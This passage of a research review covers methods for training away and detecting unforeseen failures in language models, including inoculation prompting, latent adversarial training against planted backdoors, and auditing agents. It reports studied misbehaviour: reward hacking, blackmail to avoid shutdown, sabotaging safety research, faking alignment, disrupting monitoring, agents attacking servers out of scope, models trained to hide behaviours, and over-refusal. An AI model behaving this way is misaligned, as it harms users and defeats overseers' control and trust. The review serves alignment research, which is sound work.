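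The idea resembles preventative steering, but uses a sentence instead of a vector. If someone asks the model for insecure code, it can fit the training data without becoming malicious.

Inoculation prompting lowered misbehaviour in ordinary use, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt could become a trigger for it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculation prompt that told it to be malicious and evil. The model later misbehaved again when given harmless instructions, such as to be direct and honest. Those instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

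A second experiment trained models on 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as a favourite composer, along with about 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual formatting as those answers. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten gave that name in at most 1% of answers.

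When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate was close to 100%, so the conditional failure was stronger than the original one. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying brought it back in some models but not others, with rates ranging from 0% to 90%. These models had learned from the same data with the same settings and differed only in the random choices made during training, so a trigger found in one model may not work in another.

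The standard questions measure general harm better than whether a model claims to be Hitler. On those questions, inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without the instruction and 13% with it, compared with 11% for models that had no inoculation. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every model, and only very similar instructions brought it back. The results therefore depend heavily on the wording, and these experiments are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens.

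### Making inoculation less conditional

Inoculation prompts became weaker triggers in some models when the training answers were the model's own. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers with the same instruction as the inoculation prompt. When they later used that instruction with the standard questions, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Harmless and opposite instructions no longer triggered misaligned answers. Training on its own answers also weakened the triggers in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

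The second change, including written reasoning in the training examples, lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the original instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning usually explains that the user wants a wrong answer, so it may act as a longer inoculation prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate still fell to 6.3% when the researchers trained on the same answers with the reasoning deleted.

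Some of inoculation's apparent success may come from using a fixed prompt during training. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) found that any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can tie what a model learns to that prompt, so the model shows less of everything it learned, good or bad, when the prompt is absent. Rewording the prompt across examples weakened this tie, but more of the unwanted behaviour then appeared in ordinary use. In an extreme case from *Countdown-Code*, two models cheated nearly every time with the training prompt and almost never without it.

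In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Prompts that asked for the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts. Part of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during the test, so the method did more than hide the failure behind its prompt.

Inoculation is less useful for a failure that nobody has specified, because someone has to describe the behaviour in the prompt. Alex Mallen, one of the technique's developers, says that supervised fine-tuning needs quite specific prompts, so whoever trains the model has to know how it will misbehave. But general prompts seem to work in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts.

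Inoculation prompting also may not teach the right behaviour. A model that stops agreeing with a false claim still has to reject it and give the correct answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculation rarely produced this behaviour on problems about greatest common divisors.

### Cheating in a company's own training

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) used a setup closer to ordinary commercial training. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through invented documents or hints in its prompt, then applied reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. After the model learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims.

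Anthropic's researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training using chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero on tests that resembled a chat. On some agentic tests, where the model uses tools to work through a task, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained. The chat tests were accurate, but they covered only the context in which the training had worked.

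Three remedies were effective: stopping the model from learning to cheat, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has since begun to use it in training Claude.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons why inoculation did so well there. The model learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning, both of which helped in their experiments. Cheating on a coding test may also be less closely associated with evil than insecure code or Hitler is, so the instruction has a weaker association to counteract. But Anthropic measured the 75–90% improvement without the inoculation prompt, so it does not show how the model would behave with similar instructions. When Anthropic's researchers instead rewrote the prompts afterwards and used supervised fine-tuning, misalignment persisted, especially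 on agentic tests.

### Attempts to reproduce the result

Other researchers can't inspect Anthropic's training, so several groups have tried to reproduce the effect with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute used four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). All four learned to cheat when the prompt described how. When the models had only read about the cheats in invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did.

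Wider misalignment was much less consistent. In the four runs where Olmo had learned from documents, misalignment averaged 5.7% to 12.8% across the tests. Most of the increase came from one test, in which the model could expand its role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. It did so in 15–65% of cases, depending on the run. Rates on the other tests were mostly much lower, although in one run the model tried to disrupt a monitoring system in 15% of cases, as often as it framed the colleague. One comparison model that never had the chance to cheat also became slightly more misaligned.

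Inoculation showed no clear benefit. Some of the highest rates in the framing and monitoring tests occurred with inoculation prompts. But this comparison used one small model, a single run for each prompt, and a setting that later seemed to reduce misalignment, so it is only weak evidence against Anthropic's result.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both the failure and the remedy. They gave Llama-3.3-70B coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but models that learned to cheat with an inoculation prompt scored about the same on misalignment as those that never cheated.

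They also tried to inoculate a model before the harmful training. This would be useful against an unspecified failure because a developer could do it without controlling what comes later. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then described cheating favourably, even when somebody argued against this view or asked it to criticise itself.

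But the later training on cheating made this model more misaligned than one that had never read the documents. It scored 0.37–0.55 across runs on the combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25–0.36 without the documents. A model's stated beliefs were therefore a poor guide to how later training would change it. The documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment instead of breaking it. Training on documents worked better for creating a new link. When other documents associated cheating with judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to cheat reasoned that way more.

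Learning to cheat does not always lead to broader misalignment. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B learned a wide range of tricks from a varied set of coding tasks and used them on some unfamiliar tasks, yet their scores stayed near zero on the same kinds of misalignment tests that Anthropic had used. Fine-tuning on bad examples can make both models misaligned, so they are not immune. They had to discover the tricks without reading about them first, and may have learned a collection of techniques instead of a general disposition to cheat. Alternatively, the training may have been too short, or the misalignment may depend on a cue that the tests lacked.

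Together, these results make it hard to say how likely the failure is in a new model. They cast much less doubt on what happened after Anthropic's safety training, because that comparison started with an already misaligned model and measured where the misalignment remained.

### What more varied training can do

Anthropic found a similar gap in its commercial Claude 4 models. In tests that tempted them to do harm, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. Outside that setting, the models seem to have reverted to behavior learned from general text, including stories about dangerous AI.

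Training on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting temptation in situations like those in the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set it fell to about 1%. But training on situations like the test's did not improve the results of a broader automated audit, so it made the test less useful for finding the failure without making the model much safer elsewhere.

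A very different dataset achieved the same 1% with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it also improved the audit results. In it, users facing ethical dilemmas asked for advice, so the model itself had no opportunity to do harm and used no tools. The result depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

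Varying the details around the training requests also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to ordinary harmful requests. The tools weren't useful for answering the requests, but models trained on this mixture improved somewhat faster on the tests of agentic behaviour.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report evidence of wider transfer in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, using conversations about health, law, engineering and other fields. The resulting model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour in other fields, and training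 without health or science conversations still improved answers about health.

After later fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model's health answers got worse, but its behaviour elsewhere deteriorated far less than the comparison model's. However, the comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may have come partly from reinforcement learning in general. The nine benchmarks that did not improve also show that broad transfer can leave gaps.

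Adding material about good behaviour is not enough on its own. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that made good choices. The model did better on questions similar to those documents, but the advantage faded in more realistic conversations and disappeared on agentic tasks. Kutasov and colleagues did get lasting benefits from training on documents, but their documents described Claude's intended character and reasoning, and they added safety training afterward. OpenAI followed its documents only with training in reasoning skills. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

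New failures also keep appearing in new settings. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the research that found the blackmail, describes four more kinds of misbehaviour in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Varied training can help even if nobody has predicted every context in which the model will be used, because it makes superficial cues less informative. If all the safety examples are chats, a model can fit them by behaving well only in chats. Adding tools to some of the examples breaks the association between chats and good behavior.

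The poisoned recipes show why this may not be enough. In that dataset, fish predicted poison perfectly, and adding safe recipes without fish lowered the rate of misbehaviour but left the association intact. Safe fish recipes would have contradicted it, but a developer who didn't know about the poison would include them only by chance, though broader data makes that more likely. Variety is therefore likely to work better against failures caused by gaps in safety training than against those tied to an unnoticed cue in bad data.

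## Can a model be trained against failures without examples of them?

A developer who didn't know about the poisoned fish recipes could not write examples to contradict them. Researchers have proposed two main ways to train against such a failure without examples of it. One is latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training. The other is to train the model on general principles or a description of the character it should have.

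### Disturbing a model from the inside

In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer has prompts x with correct answers y and adjusts the weights θ to reduce a loss L, which is large when the model makes y unlikely. Suppose we split the model at one layer, so that f turns a prompt into activations at that layer and g turns those activations into an output. Ordinary adversarial training disturbs the input by an amount δ:

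min_θ Σ max_δ L(g(f(x + δ)), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Latent adversarial training disturbs the hidden layer instead:

min_θ Σ max_δ L(g(f(x) + δ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In both cases, an algorithm searches for the disturbance δ, no longer than ε, that most increases the loss on the correct answer. It finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves δ slightly in that direction, shortens δ to length ε if it has grown longer, and repeats. Training then changes the weights so that the model gives the correct answer despite the disturbance. The developer supplies prompts, correct answers, a layer and a value for ε, but no example of a failure.

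A small example shows how this could remove a hidden fault. Suppose a model's score for the correct answer is 3 − 2t, and it answers wrongly when the score is below zero. The feature t is 0 on all ordinary text and rises only when a planted trigger appears. The score is therefore always 3 in ordinary training, which does little to change the −2. If the algorithm can change t by up to ε = 2, it can raise t to 2 even if nobody knows the trigger. The score then falls to −1, and training pushes the −2 towards zero.

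Finding the trigger itself would be much harder. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words there are 27 trillion possible three-word triggers, and the model's output may not show when a guess is close. Casper and colleagues hypothesise that the search is easier inside the model because hidden layers represent inputs in a more compressed and abstract form. Activations also vary continuously, so the algorithm can follow the slope of the loss instead of guessing words.

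The search can reach activations that no real input would produce. This is partly intended, since it makes up for inputs the developer didn't think of, but some of the training may go into defending against impossible states. To limit this, Casper and colleagues kept each disturbed activation within the range found in the current batch of examples. A more basic problem is that the search favors whatever makes the answer most wrong. If it can easily turn the answer into nonsense, it may never produce a subtler fault such as mild flattery.

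### The founding experiments

Casper and colleagues planted trojans, also called backdoors, in three kinds of model. They then trained each model further on clean data, using ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random disturbances. This further training included neither the triggers nor the attacks they used for testing.

The first model, ResNet-50, classified images. Four of its eight trojans responded to a patch pasted onto the image and four to a natural feature present in some images. The researchers also tested it on 18 held-out kinds of attack. The second model classified texts by whether they described someone being injured. Its eight trojans were mislabelled examples, each repeated 250 times in the training data, and the attacks on it were deceptive passages written by people.

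Making a model more robust often lowers its accuracy on clean data, so the researchers plotted the two against each other for many runs and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. The table shows how much more latent adversarial training improved this area than ordinary adversarial training did.

| Test | Extra improvement |
|---|---|
| Images, 18 held-out attacks | 68% |
| Images, patch trojans | 68% |
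| Images, natural-feature trojans | 1.5% |
| Text classification, human-written attacks | 1.1% |
| Text classification, trojans | 1.0% |

The 68% is a relative gain in area, not the share of attacks the model resisted. The advantage nearly disappeared for text and for natural image triggers, both of which are closer to a language model's failures than pasted patches are. Ordinary adversarial training was also a weak baseline in the image experiment, where it tended to make the model more vulnerable to the held-out attacks.

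The third model, Llama-2-7B, generated text. The researchers first trained it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and planted eight trojans, each of which made it produce a nonsensical string. They then trained it on 10,000 desirable examples and measured how well it still predicted the undesirable text and the strings. They ran the experiment on two datasets with the same eight trojans. Latent adversarial training removed the trojans better than ordinary adversarial training with Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, but worse with BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled harmful or harmless.

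All three methods, including random disturbances, entrenched the trojans in some settings, so the search for the worst disturbance can't be the only cause. Developers would also have trouble avoiding such settings. The results were sensitive to which layer was disturbed, and Casper and colleagues chose that layer by comparing both performance on clean data and robustness. Developers couldn't make the same comparison for a failure nobody has identified, because they couldn't measure robustness to it.

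### Targeted versions

Later work made the method stronger by using more information about the failure. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the algorithm a specific bad answer ỹ for each prompt. The algorithm searches for the disturbance that makes ỹ most likely, and the model is trained to give the desired answer y despite that disturbance.

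The researchers tested this on five models that other people had trained to give harmful answers after a secret keyword. They assumed that the defender knew roughly what the bad answers looked like but not the keyword. A reward model gave safer answers higher scores. In the model whose keyword was "SpyL4bb", the average score with the keyword present was −7.0 at first, −1.3 after ordinary preference training and 2.8 after preference training with latent disturbances. Without the keyword, the two trained versions scored about the same (4.1 and 3.9). In another model, ordinary preference training strengthened the keyword's effect, while training with latent disturbances removed most of it.

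The method also helped against jailbreaks. One attack, in which the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue, worked on Llama-3-8B 48.8% of the time. Refusal training cut this to 13.5%, and adding disturbances to the word embeddings and hidden layers cut it to 6.8%. When the researchers left out the bad answers, the method did about as well against some attacks but much worse against others.

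This is real progress against unknown triggers, but the developer needs examples of the bad behaviour and won't have them for a failure nobody specified. The targeted form has become a standard point of comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, uses a version in which the algorithm maximises L(y) − L(ỹ), which makes the correct answer less likely and the harmful one more likely.

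Even the targeted method left some unwanted knowledge recoverable. Sheshadri and colleagues used it to make a model forget potentially dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then retrained the model repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. The retraining recovered 59.9% of the score the model had lost, compared with 74.7% for the same unlearning methods without latent disturbances.

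Training against disturbances in general does not protect a model from every kind of disturbance. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) applied the original, untargeted form of latent adversarial training to Llama 2 7B and then removed the model's refusal direction from its activations. The model still refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary chat model and 38.1% for one trained with disturbed word embeddings. With 520 requests per model, the gap between the first two could be chance, but the gap to the third is too large for that. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests in the model trained with the untargeted method, up from about 54% in the ordinary model. This concentration may have made refusal easier to remove. The researchers had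 expected the training to spread refusal over many directions.

### When the correct answers contain the fault

Latent adversarial training needs no examples of the failure, but it does need correct answers. This is a problem when the failure is flattery, because the people or models that supply the answers may not regard flattery as a fault.

1. Latent adversarial training makes a model hold on to the answers its developer treats as correct.
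2. Some of those answers flatter the user.
3. A disturbance that stops the flattery therefore counts as damage, and training teaches the model to resist it.
4. So the training protects the flattery.

Step 1 follows from the formula, where y is whatever the developer put there. Sheshadri and colleagues accordingly call the method a "value-neutral technique".

Step 2 is false for arithmetic data with checked answers, but much more plausible for personal advice. OLMo 3's social sycophancy rose sharply after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the example answers taught some of it. The labels that separate good answers from bad can also be a weak training signal. In Casper and colleagues' experiment with Anthropic's data, whenever the model got better or worse at predicting preferred answers, it changed by a similar amount on rejected ones, apparently because the two sets were so alike.

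Kutasov and colleagues found a related weakness in the preference model that Anthropic used to score answers during training. They used its scores to select examples of Claude resisting temptation, and this worked even less well than having a language model check that Claude had resisted. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looked like in this setting.

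Step 3 is weaker for flattery spread thinly through good advice than for short answers that consist of little besides agreement. If one sentence in a long answer flatters the user, scrambling the whole answer raises the loss far more than removing that sentence, so training would mostly protect the answer's coherence. But if the whole answer is "Yes, you're right", scrambling it removes the agreement, so training would protect the agreement. Training would also protect honest answers in the same dataset, so the model might learn to flatter reliably in some contexts and be honest reliably in others.

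Ordinary fine-tuning on flattering answers also teaches flattery, so latent adversarial training would do extra harm only if it made the habit harder to remove. A developer could check by training two copies of a model on the same flattering answers, one with disturbances and one without, and measuring how much training on honest answers each needed before it stopped flattering. The experiments in which trojans became entrenched don't settle the question, because their clean data did not contain the trojans. The main tests by Casper, Sheshadri and their colleagues measured trojans, attacks and unwanted knowledge, not sycophancy.

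### Training on traits instead of harms

Developers can combine latent disturbances with a description of good character. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained models on only 66 statements and no harmful requests. The models learned to agree with 45 statements about traits such as conscientiousness, including "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 about sycophancy, malice and a tendency to hallucinate. The algorithm disturbed the models' activations to provoke the opposite replies.

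In Llama 3 8B, the average failure rate on six sets of harmful requests fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. The effect was much smaller in Llama 2 7B, where one automated attack still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 40%. The Llama 3 model refused 97.3% of a set of harmless requests designed to sound harmful. A model that refuses nearly everything that sounds dangerous will do well on tests of harmful requests.

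To check whether the traits mattered, Le and colleagues also trained a model to agree with the bad traits and disagree with the good ones. Three kinds of attack succeeded more often on this model than on the original, although for two of them the difference was only one or two percentage points. Two other kinds succeeded less often, and the success rate of one fell from 25% to 3%, exactly as it had with the good traits. Some of the protection must therefore have come from the training procedure rather than the traits. The models trained on the good traits learned to reject statements describing sycophancy, but the tests covered harmful requests and general ability, so they didn't measure whether the models flattered people less.

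The study also suggests that the older method may make models refuse more harmless requests than previously reported. In Le and colleagues' tests, a Llama 2 model trained with targeted latent disturbances answered only 13% of harmless requests, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 96% for theirs. The two groups used different requests, and the models may have differed too. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the method is hard to tune.

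### Anthropic's constitution

Larger projects drop the disturbances and rely on the description. Their developers hope that a model that has learned why certain conduct is good will recognise new cases by itself. The anti-scheming training of o3 and o4-mini used written principles this way. Anthropic has done the same on a larger scale with Claude's constitution, a long document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have.

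Kutasov and colleagues had language models write documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that follow it. They trained a model on these as if they were ordinary web text, then fine-tuned it on a small set of general conversations. The rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

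The researchers meant the documents and stories to improve what a model falls back on in situations its safety training doesn't cover. They supported that explanation with a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A model can also learn about the character without fully adopting it. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked what it thought itself.

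The documents didn't describe the blackmail test, and the models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenario, so the test was held out. But Anthropic had known about the blackmail since 2025, chose the tests itself and tried many versions of its training data against them. Some of the success may therefore come from choosing the data that best fixed a known problem. Kutasov and colleagues partly address this with a broader automated audit, on which their best small dataset also did well, but Anthropic designed that audit too. The researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

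### OpenAI's beneficial traits

OpenAI's work on beneficial traits has better controls. Jagadeesh and colleagues described 15 traits, including truthfulness and "de-escalatory firmness" (handling conflict calmly without giving in). A language model turned these descriptions into difficult conversations in 12 fields, each with its own marking criteria. The conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and a comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data.

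Across the 53 benchmarks, the trained model gained 9.1 percentage points on average. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of its 44 improvements and three of its declines were statistically significant. To check whether the conversations alone were responsible, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. That model improved significantly on none of ten representative benchmarks, while the one rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore depended on the description of good conduct in the reward.

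The model trained only on health conversations gave the clearest evidence of transfer. It improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, although its training conversations included no examples of such tasks.

Part of the improvement came from the trained model refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% across the alignment tests, from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations, and from 7% to 40% on tests of emotional reliance. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared answers only where neither model had refused, and the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. But in that comparison, scores hardly changed on two of the tests most relevant to hidden failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for deception in written reasoning changed by −0.003 and the score for scheming by +0.002, so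 any overall gain on those two tests came mostly from refusals.

The traits were also harder to override. When the models were prompted to act as a bad doctor, the comparison model's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt to act as a careful doctor helped both about equally. This persistence would be a problem if training had rewarded flattery as if it were kindness, and the researchers warn about locking in undesirable personas.

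### How unforeseen were the failures?

Each of the 53 benchmarks, which Jagadeesh and colleagues did not train on, measures a failure that somebody had already named. The 15 traits came from recurring concerns in AI alignment research, and many of the benchmarks came from the same research. The researchers acknowledge that a test of deception and a trait such as truthfulness may depend on the same tendency. They regard this as part of their hypothesis, since training on a few broad traits can help widely only if many failures have something in common.

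Data from 13 OpenAI models suggest that failures have something in common, but not much. The average correlation between scores on different alignment tests was 0.107. A single common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15–21% expected by chance. Improving that factor should help somewhat with many failures, including some nobody has named, but it doesn't explain most of the variation.

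Sixteen of the 53 benchmarks used data from real conversations or problems that users had reported, so they are closer to ordinary use. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 for the full set.

Some failures may also fall outside any description of good character. A model can be truthful, fair and open to correction and still have an irritating verbal habit, such as mentioning goblins, which none of the 15 traits rules out. This kind of training can therefore address an unforeseen failure only if the failure conflicts with a principle that somebody wrote down.

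### When a later reward contradicts the principles

A model also has to keep following a principle after the rest of its training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught GPT-OSS-20B a constitution with five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were arbitrary preferences, for six cheeses and for America, which made it easy to check whether the model had learned the constitution. After training on documents, example answers and rewards from a judge model, it almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. But two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model in a test of agentic misalignment.

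The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, but they had caught up after 120 steps. When the researchers also rewarded the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm learned the behaviour about as slowly, so the rule didn't cause the delay.

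In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued in their written reasoning that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", so they had not simply forgotten their principles. After the same training, the original model argued this way in only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. A principle therefore covers a new case only if the model interprets it honestly, and rewarding misbehaviour can change that interpretation without changing the principle's wording.

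Giving reasons for the rules made little difference here. One version of the constitution gave none, another said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them from American interests. Models trained on each version learned to give harmful answers at similar rates. This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues, who found that examples with ethical reasoning worked much better than examples of good behaviour alone. But their examples worked through the ethics of each situation, whereas the third constitution traced every rule to one national interest. The later training in their study also did not reward the model for breaking its principles.

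The character-trained models kept some of what they had learned. After similar training that rewarded cheating in coding environments, they cheated on unfamiliar coding tasks but still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that conflicts of this kind may have contributed to two recent incidents outside the laboratory. In one, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. In the other, a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated.

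## Can an unknown failure be found first and then corrected?

A written principle doesn't help with a fault that breaks no principle, such as the habit of mentioning goblins. A developer can instead try to turn an unspecified failure into a specified one before correcting it, in four steps:

1. Discover that the model does something unexpected, often by comparing it with an earlier version.
2. State the difference in words.
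3. Test that statement on fresh prompts, to check that it describes the model and not a few odd answers.
4. Correct the behaviour and test the model again.

OpenAI dealt with the goblins in roughly this way, but only after a safety researcher happened to notice a few. Researchers are now trying to automate the first three steps. Some use one language model to question another. Others use model diffing, which compares two models to find differences that nobody specified in advance.

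### Questioning a model

An investigator agent is a language model that interviews another model and reports what seems wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such agents work on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flattered every user, another deferred to users who were wrong, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions.

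The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways. They taught it through either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess by showing it answers that revealed nothing, and in two of the four ways they also penalised confessions.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if a judge model matched any of them to the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each model and tool.

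| Extra tool | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0 |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Forced openings for the model's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6 |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9 |
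| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

The helper model was decisive because it wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers at once. On its own, the agent often ignored its tools, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, it never used it.

A good tool can reveal behaviour that ordinary questions miss. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, and the agent rarely discovered this by chatting with it. When the helper's prompts made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the easier training against confession.

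Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those instead. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those without them. The summaries for one model clearly described the planted behaviour, enthusiasm that grew over a conversation, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

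The agent's success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. It averaged 51.3% across tools for models taught through documents and given the easier training against confession, but 22.2% for those taught through conversations and penalised for confessing. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the agent do worse. Tools that read or changed the model's activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it on the models penalised for confessing.

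The agent reliably found constant flattery just by chatting, because it appeared in ordinary answers. It found deference to mistaken users, the other behaviour closest to sycophancy, in only 17 of 64 runs, because this appears only when a user says something wrong. Petri's longer conversations raised that to 41 of 64 runs. A developer who relied on open-ended chat could therefore find the flattery and miss the deference.

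These success rates are generous in that an attempt could count as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. Every model also had something to find, so the results can't show how often the agent would report a serious fault in a model without one. A developer would have to check each guess on fresh prompts before training against it.

### Comparing two models' answers

An investigator that sees only one model can't tell which of the model's behaviors are new. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after a change. Its pipeline groups prompts by topic and collects answers from both versions. For each group, a language model reads pairs of answers, typically 20, and writes a hypothesis about how the versions differ.

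A second language model then tests the hypothesis. It sees an answer to a held-out prompt, without being told which version wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits the description of each version. If the hypothesis is useful, these scores will separate the two versions. With m hypotheses, the pipeline sorts their p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p_k ≤ 0.05 × k/m.

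It accepts the first k hypotheses. This limits the expected share of false discoveries to about 5%, however many hypotheses the pipeline tries.

To test the pipeline, the researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They ran the pipeline four times per persona, using prompts about the other 35 personas. In all 144 runs, at least one group of prompts led to a correct description, and on average 65% of the groups did. The other groups usually led to a related but less specific description, so a developer who used only one group would often have learned only roughly what had changed.

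An instruction to adopt a persona is a strong and uniform change. The researchers also examined three real interventions whose full effects nobody knew. The table shows how many hypotheses passed the test, averaged over three runs.

| Intervention | Personality and values (135 hypotheses) | Open-ended completions (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
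| Editing ten facts in Llama's weights | 41.0 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Making Llama forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.67 |

Editing facts caused the most surprising changes. After edits to facts such as the capital of Albania, the model drifted into politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union when asked about other things. It described entertainers as political figures and became more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" showed almost no difference, so a developer who used only that test would have missed these changes.

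The model that had forgotten Harry Potter showed no reliable change on questions about personality and values. But when completing sentences about people and other named subjects, it left more blanks and made more factual errors. The effect was mild, and the researchers would have missed it if they had used only the questions about personality and values.

An accepted hypothesis can be wrong in some details, because it only has to help the second model tell the versions apart, and the pipeline tends to combine several differences into one long statement. Pope and colleagues therefore also have a language model summarise the recurring themes, but they don't test those summaries statistically. The method costs only about nine cents per hypothesis, and researchers could use it to look for side effects of steering that no one has thought of. However, it examines typical answers to single prompts,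 so it may miss rare failures and those that develop over a conversation.

### The assumption that two comparisons missed

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tried two ways of comparing answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. The first used a language model to describe the differences within each pair of answers, then grouped similar descriptions. The second ran the answers through another model with a sparse autoencoder to find recognisable features that appeared more often in one set.

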